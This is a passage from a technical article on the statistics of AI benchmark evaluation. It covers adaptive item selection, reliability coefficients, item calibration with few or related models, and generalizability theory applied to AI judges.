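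Hofmann and colleagues tested their version, Fluid Benchmarking, on six language models during training, using six benchmarks and 61 to 94 saved checkpoints of each model. To measure how much a training curve jumps around, they added up the sizes of the score changes from one checkpoint to the next and divided the sum by the overall gain, so a smoothly rising curve would score about 1. They also measured the distance between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another benchmark of the same capability.

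| Method | Jumpiness, 100 items | Jumpiness, 500 items | Rank distance, 100 items | Rank distance, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, scored by accuracy | 19.8 | 10.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Random items, scored by ability | 17.8 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 6.1 | 4.9 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

The middle row separates the effect of scoring from that of item choice. Scoring by ability brought the ranks on different benchmarks closer together but hardly changed the jumpiness. Choosing the items cut the jumpiness by more than half, as the theory predicts, because better-matched items reduce the error of each estimate. With 500 items, the advantage in rank distance almost disappeared.

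The method can also determine when to end a test. In one demonstration, Hofmann and colleagues stopped once the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. One AI model needed about 20 items early in its training and more than 80 midway through. A test of fixed length would have used too many items at some checkpoints and too few at others.

These results are strong for tracking an AI model during training, but they are weaker evidence about ranking today's leading AI models, because the six AI models were older and mostly small. Items that none of the 102 calibration models solved all get the same maximum difficulty, so adaptive selection has no basis for choosing among them when it tests a stronger AI model. Hofmann and colleagues therefore advise updating the item response model regularly.

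An adaptive test matches items to each AI model's ability, so every model gets roughly half of its items right and accuracy no longer ranks the models. Comparing their ability estimates instead depends on the item parameters being correct. Two models may also answer few of the same items, which removes most of the benefit of a paired comparison.

Wang and colleagues create new items when an AI model falls outside the range that the existing items cover. Their program adds complications to a basic request, such as a length limit or a role to play, until the model succeeds about half the time. Nine reference models then attempt each new item 40 times to place it on the existing scale. This works best for small extensions. If the new model is far stronger than the reference models, one of them might have a 2% chance of succeeding on a new item, which averages less than one success in 40 attempts.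 The difficulty of the items meant to extend the scale would then be very uncertain.

### Using the way an AI model solves easy items

Two AI models can both solve an item, but one may find the bug at once while the other tries six wrong fixes first. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether such differences predict ability on harder items. The study groups AI models by the half-year in which they were released. It counts an item as saturated if the three strongest AI models of the previous half-year all solved it. For each newer AI model, the prediction methods see only transcripts of saturated items that it solved, so they cannot use right and wrong answers to predict its ability on the remaining, harder items.

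The most successful method had an AI judge compare pairs of transcripts. Across 16 newer AI models, its mean squared error was 0.26, against 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of models from the previous half-year. Scoring transcripts one at a time gave an error of 1.01, which was not significantly better than the baseline. Two methods that relied on features of the text, such as its length, were not significantly better either.

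A saturated item can still provide information, but the 2PL model cannot use it because its only data are whether answers were right or wrong. The size of the improvement partly reflects a weak baseline. AI models were getting better, so the previous half-year's average was bound to be too low, and a forecast that allowed for progress would probably have done better. The improvement was significant only in coding and cybersecurity, where transcripts record many steps and uses of tools, and not in science or mathematics.

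The method also failed on the first widely available reasoning models, a case where evaluators would have needed it. These models, from early 2025, work through a problem at length before answering, and they were much better at mathematics than their predecessors. The judge, calibrated on AI models from late 2024, underestimated their ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The mean squared error was 6.20 for five reasoning models and 0.24 for three others. Hiding the reasoning from the judge still left an error of 3.37. The relationship between how an AI model works and its ability had changed with the population.

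### Why the leaders can be the best-measured

Zhu found that the median standard error of ability fell from 0.187 in the lowest fifth of AI models to 0.084 in the highest. Zhu had expected the opposite, because saturation should make standard errors largest for the strongest models. For two AI models with the median error to differ significantly at the 5% level, their abilities must be about 0.52 apart in the lowest fifth, but only about 0.23 apart in the highest.

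This is because developers and leaderboards test leading AI models on more benchmarks. Ability and related factors explained 13% of the variation in standard errors, and adding the number of scores for each model raised this to 69%. The standard errors also closely followed the test information formula, with a rank correlation of 0.975 between them and one divided by the square root of the information.

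This can be true even when individual benchmarks are saturated. A near-perfect score on an old benchmark gives little information about a leading AI model's ability, but that model has usually been tested on several newer, harder benchmarks too. An old or obscure AI model may have only two or three scores in total. Zhu's result therefore applies to a scale that pools many benchmarks, and depends on treating all 64 as measures of one ability. Someone who ranks AI models on a single benchmark cannot assume the same precision.

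### What to report with a coefficient

Anyone who publishes a reliability or a PRMSE should also publish the model population and the standard error at several levels of ability, or of accuracy if the leaderboard ranks by accuracy. The model population is the list of AI models, the rule for including them, the date and the settings. For the 500-item benchmark, the standard errors would be at most 2.2 points at a true accuracy of 50%, 2.0 at 70%, 1.3 at 90% and 0.8 at 97%. If the leaderboard ranks by estimated ability, the publisher can plot the standard error against ability and mark where the leading AI models lie.

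Readers can use these figures to work out the reliability for their own set of models. Suppose a buyer shortlists AI models by price, and they score around 90% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The standard error at 90% is 1.34 points before rounding, so the error variance is 1.34² = 1.8, and the variance of the observed scores is 2.4² = 5.8. The reliability for that shortlist is 1 − 1.8 / 5.8, or about 0.69, even if the leaderboard correctly reports 0.98 for its full list.

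## Estimating the coefficients from few and related AI models

The coefficients for the three-item test came from item parameters and an ability distribution that Liu and colleagues chose. With a real benchmark, an evaluator has to estimate both from the response matrix, so any published reliability or PRMSE has a standard error. That error depends on how many AI models took the test and how closely related they are.

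### Computing the coefficients by simulation

Long tests need an approximation even when the item parameters are known. The exact PRMSE is a sum over every possible row of answers. Three items have 2³ = 8 possible rows, 32 items have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, and 500 items have a number of rows with 151 digits. Monte Carlo simulation replaces the full sum with a large random sample of rows:

1. Draw many abilities from the distribution in the model population.
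2. For each ability, use the response model to work out the chance of a right answer on every item, and draw a right or wrong answer with that chance.
3. Compute the score of interest, such as the EAP score, for each simulated row.
4. For PRMSE, regress ability on the EAP score. For reliability, regress the score on its true score. The R-squared is the coefficient.

The true summed score at a given ability is the sum of the probabilities of answering each item correctly. The true EAP score has no such formula on a long test, but we can simulate a second set of answers at each ability, score it, and correlate the two sets of scores, as with parallel forms.

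Sung and Liu (2025), in *Asymptotic Standard Errors for Reliability Coefficients in Item Response Theory*, used one million draws for a 32-item test with a PRMSE of 0.89. This gives a simulation error of about 0.0002, and even with 10,000 draws the error would be only about 0.002. However, more draws do not reduce errors in the item parameters used in the simulation.

### Sampling error with real test-takers

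Instead of simulating rows, one can average over the rows that real test-takers produced. For PRMSE, the result is called empirical reliability in mirt. The item parameters and the averages both come from the same sample, so the estimate has two sources of error. Sung and Liu derived standard errors that account for both, then checked them on simulated data. They generated 500 data sets for each combination of test length and sample size, using 2PL items with discriminations between 0.5 and 2.

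The table compares the population values with the results from samples of 250 test-takers. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the population value.

| Items | PRMSE | Average estimate | Coverage | Reliability of EAP score | Average estimate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.700 | 0.708 | 92.0% | 0.717 | 0.730 | 90.8% |
| 16 | 0.801 | 0.806 | 91.6% | 0.808 | 0.821 | 92.0% |
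| 32 | 0.891 | 0.893 | 92.0% | 0.896 | 0.915 | 95.2% |

The estimates of both coefficients were too high on average, and most of the intervals missed the population value too often. With 1,000 test-takers, no average estimate was off by more than 0.005 and coverage was close to 95% throughout.

Reliability was harder to estimate than PRMSE. Its estimate can exceed 1 because the numerator and denominator are calculated separately, whereas the PRMSE estimate cannot because its denominator contains its numerator. In one condition, with 16 items scored in five ordered categories, 14 of the 500 samples of 250 test-takers gave a reliability estimate above 1. Sung and Liu also tried a formula that keeps the estimate below 1, but in that condition it was too low on average, at 0.856 instead of 0.891.

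The upward bias comes from estimating the true score. At each of 61 abilities, the method averages the test-takers' scores, giving more weight to people whose answers are especially probable at that ability. On a long test, only people very close to that ability get much weight, so each average is noisy. The method then squares these averages, and the noise makes the squares too large on average. A further set of simulations, with reliability held near 0.80, fits this explanation. With 250 test-takers, the bias grew from 0.011 on 8 items to 0.017 on 32.

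A benchmark of 500 items would make this much worse. The 61 abilities are 0.2 apart, while the standard error of a typical AI model's ability was about 0.07 in the earlier 500-item example. With forty AI models, some of the 61 averages would depend almost entirely on one model. Simulating new answers from the fitted item parameters is a safer way to estimate the reliability of EAP scores on a benchmark of that length.

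### The gap in the SAT12 example

Sung and Liu also analysed SAT12, a data set of 600 school students' answers to 32 science questions. The reliability of the EAP score was 0.918 (95% interval 0.847 to 0.990), and the PRMSE was 0.838 (interval 0.821 to 0.856). The gap between the two, 0.080, is far wider than the gap of 0.005 in the simulations with 32 items.

If the gap were real, the squared correlation between ability and the true EAP score would be 0.838 / 0.918 = 0.913, lower than the 0.964 for the three-item test. A 32-item test should normally track ability more closely than that, unless its items leave much of the ability range uncovered.

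Estimation error is a more likely explanation for most of the gap. The interval for reliability includes 0.85, which would shrink the gap to about 0.01, and the estimator tends to overestimate reliability. The estimate's standard error was 0.036, more than three times the average in the simulations with 500 test-takers and 32 items. The response model may also fit the students' answers imperfectly, which was impossible by design in the simulations. Simulating from the fitted item parameters would show how large a gap to expect if the response model were correct.

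### Calibrating on a dozen AI models

The small sample size in those simulations was 250, but many benchmarks have results for far fewer AI models. How much precision is lost depends on the coefficient. For accuracy, the binomial formula gives a limit on the error variance without any item parameters, so a small sample mainly affects the estimate of how widely the AI models vary. The next table uses the same 500-item benchmark and two groups as before, one ranging from weak to strong AI models and one with only leading models. We assume that the error variance is known and the scores are normally distributed.

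| Independent AI models | 95% interval, wide group (reliability 0.98) | 95% interval, leading group (reliability 0.68) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.963 to 0.994 | 0.37 to 0.89 |
| 40 | 0.973 to 0.989 | 0.53 to 0.81 |
| 250 | 0.978 to 0.985 | 0.62 to 0.73 |

Testing a dozen AI models is enough to establish that the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, but it provides very little evidence about the benchmark's reliability among the leading models.

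PRMSE also requires the item parameters, which are much harder to estimate from a few AI models. Under the Rasch model, each AI model contributes at most 0.25 to the information about an item's difficulty. With twelve AI models, the standard error of that difficulty is therefore at least 0.58, more than half a standard deviation of ability, even if every model's ability is known exactly.

In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 AI models on most of their 25 benchmarks. They chose the models from across a public ranking, with extra ones from the top and bottom, and ran each up to 32 times on every item before fitting a Rasch model. Repeated runs reduce the noise in each AI model's success rate but, as Takayama and Shimizu point out, they don't add independent test-takers. Suppose AI models' particular strengths and weaknesses on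 single items shift their log-odds of success by a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over 12 AI models then leaves an error of about 0.29 in the item's difficulty, however many times each one runs.

To check their sample size, Sun and colleagues left out one AI model at a time and took the results as evidence that 12 were enough for stable difficulty estimates. Leaving out one model is a weak test of accuracy. For a simple average of 12 values, dropping one changes the average by only about a third of its standard error, so estimates can look stable and still be far from the truth. Sun and colleagues also picked AI models that differ widely in ability, so a reliability calculated over those 12 would not apply to a typical shortlist.

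The 2PL model needs more data because it also estimates a discrimination for every item. An item's information depends on the square of its discrimination, so errors in the estimates don't average out. Suppose an item's true discrimination is 1.5, and the estimate is right on average but has a standard error of 0.75. The squared estimate then averages 1.5² + 0.75² = 2.81 instead of 2.25, so on average the item appears 25% more informative than it is. If this happens on many items, the benchmark seems to measure ability more precisely than it does, and PRMSE comes out too high.

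The usual remedy is a prior distribution, which pulls each parameter towards a typical value unless the answers are strong evidence against it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* fitted two parameters per item to the answers of 24 AI models. It placed normal priors on abilities and item parameters, forced discriminations to be positive and dropped items that every model got right or every model got wrong. The paper describes using priors as more stable than fitting without them, but not as a full solution. With 24 answers per item, the prior also strongly influences the estimated discriminations, and therefore any PRMSE computed from them. An evaluator should therefore repeat the calculation with a weaker and a stronger prior.

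### Thousands of related checkpoints

Public leaderboards of open AI models provide large samples. Takayama and Shimizu, for example, analysed 6,544 entries with results on MMLU. But many entries are related to other models, because they are fine-tunes, which developers make by training an existing AI model further, or merges of several existing models. A fine-tune keeps most of what its parent learned, so its results partly repeat the parent's.

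Survey statisticians have a standard formula for samples of this kind. If n AI models belong to families of m members each, and results within a family correlate at ρ, then

Effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

This is the number of unrelated AI models that would give an average the same precision. For 5,000 checkpoints in 50 families of 100:

| Correlation within families | Effective sample size | Factor by which ordinary standard errors are too small |
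|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 459 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 99 | 7.1 |
| 0.9 | 55 | 9.5 |

Adding more fine-tunes from the same families hardly improves the estimates. If the correlation within families is 0.5, even a million checkpoints from these 50 families would provide only about as much information as 100 unrelated AI models.

The similarity of related models' abilities affects how well an evaluator can estimate the spread of ability. Estimates of item parameters depend most on whether related models succeed and fail on the same items more often than their abilities predict. If the models in a family are equally able but make unrelated mistakes, they still provide a lot of information about items near their level, but if they repeat their parent's mistakes, they add little to what the parent provides.

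Takayama and Shimizu found signs of such shared patterns. On MMLU's questions about government and politics, they plotted each AI model's estimated ability against the average probability it gave to the right option. The models split into branches instead of following a single curve, and one branch consisted mostly of models derived from Mistral, a family of open AI models. The branches nearly merged when the average gave more weight to items with higher discrimination. But the estimation method itself ties ability to this weighted average, so the merging doesn't show that the family differences are harmless.

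Their standard errors for item parameters allow for any dependence among one AI model's answers but assume that different AI models are independent. They note that related models can violate this assumption. A natural change would be to group the answers by family rather than by model. An evaluator can do the same with a bootstrap by drawing whole families with replacement, refitting the response model each time and recording how much the coefficient varies. This requires knowing which models are related, and it works poorly with few families. Removing near-copies before the analysis, as Land and Bikel did, is simpler but leaves fewer AI models for calibration.

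### Abilities that are not normally distributed

Most software assumes that ability is normally distributed. The AI models on a leaderboard could easily form clusters instead, with many small open models at one level and a few leading models far above them.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from human tests. Lee (2026), in *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?*, fitted response models to 504 data sets, once with a normal distribution of ability and once with a flexible one estimated from the answers. In 56% of the data sets, the two cumulative distributions differed by more than 10 percentage points at some ability level, and in 18.5% by more than 20.

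The effect on reliability depended on whether Lee re-estimated the item parameters. With these held fixed, changing the distribution shifted a measure similar to reliability by a median of only 0.002. When Lee re-estimated them too, marginal reliability changed by a median of 0.025, and by more than 0.05 in 27% of the data sets. Individual scores shifted by a median of 0.09 standard deviations. A reliability coefficient can therefore stay almost the same while scores change enough to reorder those that are close together.

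These data sets each had at least 500 people, and the median test had 19 items. On a benchmark with hundreds of items, an AI model's EAP score depends largely on its answers, so the assumed distribution has less direct influence on the score. The assumed distribution is a greater concern for the item parameters. A few dozen AI models are too few to estimate a flexible distribution well, so evaluators who suspect that the models form clusters may be unable to correct for them.

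### How four estimation methods perform

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, examined small samples and unusual ability distributions together. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated response matrices under three common response models. Across 18,000 conditions, they compared four methods that recent benchmark studies use:

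- Marginal maximum likelihood averages over the assumed distribution of ability and finds the item parameters that make the observed answers most probable.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of abilities and item parameters, whose variation measures the uncertainty.
- Variational inference replaces the full distribution of plausible values with a simpler one that is quicker to fit.
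- A pseudo-Siamese neural network uses one branch to produce abilities and another to produce item parameters, and trains both to predict the answers.

Jiang and colleagues judged the methods on whether they could run and on how well they ranked the AI models, predicted their performance and described the items. The classical methods could require too much computation to run on large benchmarks. The methods that scale better could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few AI models or their abilities were not normally distributed. An evaluator with a large benchmark and few AI models may therefore have no good option. Jiang and colleagues conclude that trustworthy use depends on having enough AI models and running diagnostic checks on the fitted model.

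*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* found that py-irt, a package based on variational inference, was substantially less accurate than the other methods tested. It also warns that mirt, which usually uses marginal maximum likelihood, can fail when nearly every AI model gives the same answer to an item, or when two items have almost identical answers.

Variational inference can also make the results look too certain. For this reason, *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) measured uncertainty with split halves. In one of its more complicated response models, the intervals were about ten times narrower than standard errors that rely on fewer assumptions. Longer runs reversed the direction of two of the nine effects of interest, and the paper did not report the estimates.

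Simulated answers follow a response model exactly, so the results of Jiang and colleagues don't show how much worse the estimates get when real answers violate the model's assumptions. Their approach can still help check a single benchmark. A developer with 40 AI models and 1,000 items can simulate matrices of that size from the fitted parameters, refit the response model to each one and compare the resulting PRMSEs with the value used to generate the data. If they are 0.03 too high on average, the published estimate is probably too high by a similar amount.

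### Uncertainty about the item parameters

The usual way to compute a PRMSE treats the estimated item parameters as exact. A calculation that accounts for their uncertainty would draw many plausible sets of item parameters, run the Monte Carlo procedure with each set and report the range of results.

*Laplace-PSN-IRT* attempts to supply such plausible values for the neural network in *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which gives a single estimate for each ability and item parameter. Without retraining the network, the new method places a normal distribution around the trained weights of its last layer, with a width that depends on how quickly the fit worsens as the weights change.

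The method worked only for some parameters. The study compared predicted chances of success with actual success rates on answers not used in the fit. The average mismatch was 0.05 to 0.07 when only ability was uncertain. It rose to between 0.18 and 0.26 when difficulty and discrimination were both uncertain, because the formula multiplies them and their errors compound. Holding discrimination fixed reduced the mismatch to 0.08, so the study reports its results that way. A PRMSE based on these draws would therefore leave out uncertainty about discrimination.

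Only 2 of 66 pairs of AI models were clearly separated, but much of the reported uncertainty probably comes from the approximation. The models answered 29,309 items, so the standard error of each accuracy is at most about 0.3 percentage points. An ordinary comparison of accuracies would therefore separate any two models more than about one point apart. The estimated abilities ranged from −7.4 to 6.8, so it is very unlikely that the other 64 pairs all had accuracies within one point of each other.

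The study also used the uncertainty about difficulty to choose informative items. In 8 of 10 comparisons, these items reproduced the full ranking better than items picked from single estimates. However, neither method reliably beat random selection.

### Using answer probabilities

When an AI model picks option B, a response matrix records only whether B is right. The model may have given B a probability of 0.95 or 0.40, and those two answers are different evidence about its ability. Takayama and Shimizu use the probability of the right option, q, directly in the 2PL model. If μ is the chance of success that the response model predicts, each answer contributes

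q log μ + (1 − q) log(1 − μ)

When q is 0 or 1, this formula is the ordinary log-likelihood of a wrong or right answer, so it can combine AI models whose probabilities are available with those whose probabilities are not. The method requires q to equal μ on average. A number between 0 and 1 cannot vary more than a right-or-wrong answer with the same average, and it usually varies less, so each AI model provides more information about the items.

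Takayama and Shimizu tested this in simulations with 100 items. In every format, the errors in the item parameters fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of AI models, but they were smallest with probabilities. Adding 50 AI models with probabilities to 100 with right-or-wrong answers reduced the errors slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. The benefit depends on how much the probabilities vary, which they assumed rather than measured from real AI models.

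Adding AI models with right-or-wrong answers to a set of 100 models with answer probabilities at first made the item estimates worse. The method gives every observation equal weight, so the noisier right-or-wrong answers diluted the more precise probabilities.

Real data also violated the assumption about averages. For 22 AI models, Takayama and Shimizu had probabilities from the Open LLM Leaderboard and right-or-wrong answers from HELM, and the right-or-wrong answers tended to give higher ability estimates. The difference in format can cause this. In an extreme case, an AI model that gives the right option a probability of 0.60 on every item has an average probability of 0.60 but gets every item right if it always chooses the most probable option. Differences in prompts may also have contributed. Part of an apparent gap between two AI models could therefore come from the format of their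 data.

Probabilities are also unavailable for many of the AI models that readers most want to compare. Some companies don't release them, and a model that reasons at length before answering has no directly comparable probability at the start of its reply. The method is therefore more useful for calibrating items on open models than for measuring the leading ones. Related models also remain dependent, since a fine-tuned model can inherit its parent's probabilities just as it can inherit its answers.

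## What counts as error when an AI model can be run again

If an AI model gives the same answers to the same 500 items in two runs and scores 70% each time, the binomial formula still gives that accuracy a standard error of up to 2.0 points. For reliability, any difference between scores that doesn't come from ability counts as error, whether or not it is random. In *A causal theory of error scores*, van Bork, Rhemtulla and colleagues observe that test theorists think hard about what hidden variables mean but usually leave the meaning of error implicit. Evaluators of AI models have to make it explicit, because they can repeat a run, reword a prompt or change a judge, and each gives a different error.

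### Two readings of a probability

A true score can be read as an average over one test-taker's repetitions or over test-takers of equal ability, and the probability of a right answer can be read in the same two ways. Holland (1990) discussed these as the "stochastic subject" and random sampling interpretations in *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models*.

Both readings go back to the early response models. In *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, Rasch assumed that each encounter between a person and an item has its own probability of a correct answer. Birnbaum presented the 2PL in the 1968 chapter *Some Latent Trait Models* and instead defined the probability for a randomly selected examinee of a given ability.

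*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) gives the example of John, who has a 0.70 probability of answering an item correctly. In the sampling reading, this means that 70% of people with John's ability always answer it correctly and 30% always answer it incorrectly, so John's own response is not random.

The readings agree if every test-taker of a given ability has the same chance of answering the item correctly, an assumption called local homogeneity. Borsboom and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't follow from the rest of the response model, and they call it untestable because people would have to take the same test many times with their memories wiped in between. But an AI model can start each run with no memory of the last, so evaluators can test the assumption by running each AI model many times on each item and checking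 whether AI models of equal ability have the same success rate on it.

The law of total variance shows what depends on the result. Let P be the share of equally able AI models that get an item right in one run, and let p be a single model's own chance. Then

P(1 − P) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

The left side is the error variance of one answer in the response model. On the right, the first term is variation between runs of the same AI model, and the second is variation between AI models of equal ability. Here are three ways to get P = 0.70:

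| Chances of equally able AI models | Variance between runs | Variance between AI models | Standard error on 500 such items, one run | Standard error, very many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All have 0.70 | 0.21 | 0 | 2.0 points | 0 |
| Half have 0.90, half have 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 70% always right, 30% always wrong | 0 | 0.21 | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |

A response matrix from a single run looks the same in all three cases, and so does its reliability.

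### When the answers never change

An AI model that always gives the same answers belongs in the bottom row of the table. Van der Linden (1979), in *Binomial Test Models and Item Difficulty*, noted that fixed answers contain no measurement error in the classical sense, because the observed score equals its average over repetitions. The only remaining error comes from using a sample of items to estimate performance on a larger collection.

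This error comes from the AI model's particular strengths and gaps. It may be able to apply one theorem but not another of the same difficulty, and the benchmark may happen to include a question on the first. For this reason, two AI models of equal ability could score 71% and 69% every time they are run. Adding items to the benchmark can reduce this error, but repeating the runs can't.

Stronger AI models may be moving towards the bottom row. *CyclicJudge* (2026) estimated the variance between repeated replies to the same prompt on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that AI judges score, and found that it fell as capability rose. Evaluators can also mistake a technical fault for stability. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Atul Anand asked AI judges to repeat their judgments through a service that stored earlier replies. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were stored copies, which made the judges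 look perfectly consistent. Readers usually can't check for this. Of the 227 papers Anand examined that used a judge to compare systems, only about a fifth stated whether they had repeated the evaluation.

### Items, runs, prompts and judges

A score can change because the evaluator uses different items, runs the AI model again, changes the prompt or settings, or uses a different judge for free-text replies. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes between conditions that an evaluator can sample and choices that stay fixed. Items, prompt wordings and runs are sampled, and averaging over more of them reduces the error they cause. Temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and the scoring method are fixed. Averaging over twenty wordings at one temperature doesn't show what would happen at another, so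 the paper recommends reporting how much the result changes when these choices change.

Prompt wordings count as a sample only if they are all versions of the same request. The paper requires them to share the task or rubric, the benchmark content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring mode. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* makes a similar distinction for judges' prompts. It treats typos, extra line breaks and synonyms as noise around one prompt, but a restructured prompt as a new measuring instrument.

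When one judge scores one reply per question, *CyclicJudge* attributes more than 94% of the variance in an AI model's average MT-Bench score to differences in how strict judges are overall. That figure exaggerates the problem for a ranking, because a judge that gives every AI model one point less changes all the scores but not their order. The order changes only if the judge is stricter with some AI models than with others, so we need to separate these two effects.

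### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a book in 1972, splits the error into named sources. The analyst chooses an object of measurement, which is whatever the scores should compare, and facets, which are the conditions that vary. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), for example, takes the people who write the essays as the object, with writing tasks and raters as facets. Anand takes AI systems as the object, with items and judges as facets, and divides each score into

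score = average + s + i + j + si + sj + ij + sij + e

The letters s, i and j stand for system, item and judge. The term si is how much better or worse a system does on one item than its overall level and the item's difficulty would predict, so it includes the strengths and gaps described above. The term sj is how much more or less generously one judge scores a system than other judges do, after allowing for that judge's general strictness. The term e is the variation in scores when the same judge scores the same reply again.

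With nᵢ items, nⱼ judges and nᵣ repeated judgments, the error variance for comparing systems is

Error variance = Var(si)/nᵢ + Var(sj)/nⱼ + Var(sij)/(nᵢnⱼ) + Var(e)/(nᵢnⱼnᵣ)

and the generalizability coefficient is

Var(s) / (Var(s) + error variance)

The error variance omits the terms i, j and ij because every system faces the same items and judges, so a hard item or a strict judge lowers all the scores together. If the evaluator compares a system with a fixed standard, such as a pass mark of 4 out of 5, these terms no longer cancel, and the error variance must also include Var(i)/nᵢ + Var(j)/nⱼ + Var(ij)/(nᵢnⱼ). If there are no judges and each system takes the test once, the coefficient equals Cronbach's alpha.

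Anand collected about 350,000 judgments. The main design had 42 systems, each of them one of 14 AI models with one of three prompt configurations. Nine AI judges scored every reply three times on a scale from 0 to 5. On the MT-Bench items, Var(s) was 0.044, Var(si) was 0.286 and Var(sij) was 0.267. The paper's other results imply about 0.029 for Var(sj) and 0.10 for Var(e). For 30 items, one judge and one judgment,

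Error variance = 0.286/30 + 0.029 + 0.267/30 + 0.10/30 = 0.051

and the coefficient is 0.044 / (0.044 + 0.051) = 0.46. The systems wrote only one reply to each item, so variation between their own runs is part of Var(si) here.

The error variance also gives the minimum detectable difference, the smallest gap between two systems' scores that is significant at the 5% level:

Minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

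Here it is 0.63 points on the five-point range. The name is slightly overstated, because a true difference of exactly this size would reach significance only about half the time. The true difference would have to be about 1.4 times as large to reach significance 80% of the time.

The same components predict the effect of other designs:

| Items | Judges | Judgments of each reply per judge | Generalizability coefficient | Minimum detectable difference |
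|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 1 | 10 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| 80 | 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 2 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 80 | 9 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.24 |

Two judges scoring 30 items do as well as one judge scoring 1,000, with only 60 judgments per system. Asking the same judge ten times hardly helps.

### Why more items cannot replace a second judge

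With one judge, nⱼ is 1. As the number of items grows, every term of the error variance shrinks towards zero except Var(sj), which is not divided by the number of items. The coefficient therefore approaches

Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(sj))

and can't go above it. Suppose a judge gives higher marks to long replies and one AI model always writes long replies. The bonus recurs on every item, so averaging over items preserves it. An unlimited number of items would establish exactly how this judge scores each system, but not how other judges would.

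The height of the ceiling depends on which judges count as acceptable. Anand's nine included a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one, and a second copy of a judge already in the panel, reached through another provider. Anand treats the other six, all current AI models, as the panel an evaluator would really use:

| Item set | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed for 0.80, from nine | Judges needed for 0.80, from six |
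|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Items screened to separate systems | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

The numbers of judges needed are for 30 items and three judgments per reply. With the six current judges, a single judge can reach 0.80 on three of the four item sets. On MT-Bench, the 95% interval for the ceiling runs from 0.68 to 0.87, which is too wide to confirm or rule out Anand's conclusion that no number of items would be enough. The algebra guarantees that a ceiling exists, but its height is estimated from only 42 systems and a few judges.

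The judges also have to differ from one another. In a separate test with five open-weight judges, those from different model families disagreed about 2.2 times as much as those from the same family. Using the same judge through two providers adds almost no variety, since it produced at most 5% of the disagreement between distinct current judges.

Changing the scoring instructions can improve reliability as much as adding judges. Anand rescored MT-Bench with the benchmark's own template, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers. On the systems, items and judges common to both versions, the ceiling rose from 0.62 to 0.80, and the number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.80 fell from 18 to 3.

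Human judges also disagree about particular systems. On SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings, this disagreement was 0.07 to 0.13 times the variance between systems for AI judges, 0.34 times for human experts and 0.67 times for crowd workers. But agreement among judges doesn't prove that they are right. Going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised the coefficient on SummEval from 0.71 to 0.96, while the rank correlation with the experts' consensus rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

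### Published improvements and detectable differences

With 30 items, one judge and one judgment, the minimum detectable difference ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points across the four item sets. It was largest on the screened items, but systems' average scores also spanned 2.63 points there, compared with 1.09 on MT-Bench. Measured in standard deviations of the systems' scores, the minimum detectable difference was smaller on the screened items (1.8) than on MT-Bench (2.7).

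Anand also gathered 60 improvements from published papers and converted them to the same scale. The median improvement was 0.28 points. The seventeen on MT-Bench had a median of 0.17, and all were smaller than 0.54, the minimum detectable difference for the benchmark's full 80 items.

That comparison is harsh on the papers for two reasons. The 0.54 figure comes from the nine-judge panel and a generic rubric, not from the benchmark's own scoring. It also describes two systems drawn at random from the 42, whereas a paper often compares two versions of one AI model. If the two versions reply in a similar style, a judge's preference for that style affects both scores and partly cancels out when the scores are compared.

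A paper may also claim only that its method does better according to one named judge. Var(sj) is then not error, and the minimum detectable difference at 80 items drops to about 0.25. The median improvement of 0.17 is still smaller than that, so it seems right that many of these gains are within the noise, though "all seventeen" is probably too strong.

### Comparing replies in pairs

Judges can also choose the better of two replies instead of scoring each one. Anand compared 12 systems with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 items, using four judges who saw each pair of replies in both orders. With incomplete data dropped, the ceiling for a single judge was 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1. It stayed between 0.954 and 0.974 when the AI models from 2023 were excluded. The judges evidently agree more about which reply is better than about what score it deserves. Some of the improvement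 over pointwise scoring may come from the choice of judges, since the pointwise ceilings had already reached 0.93 with the six current judges.

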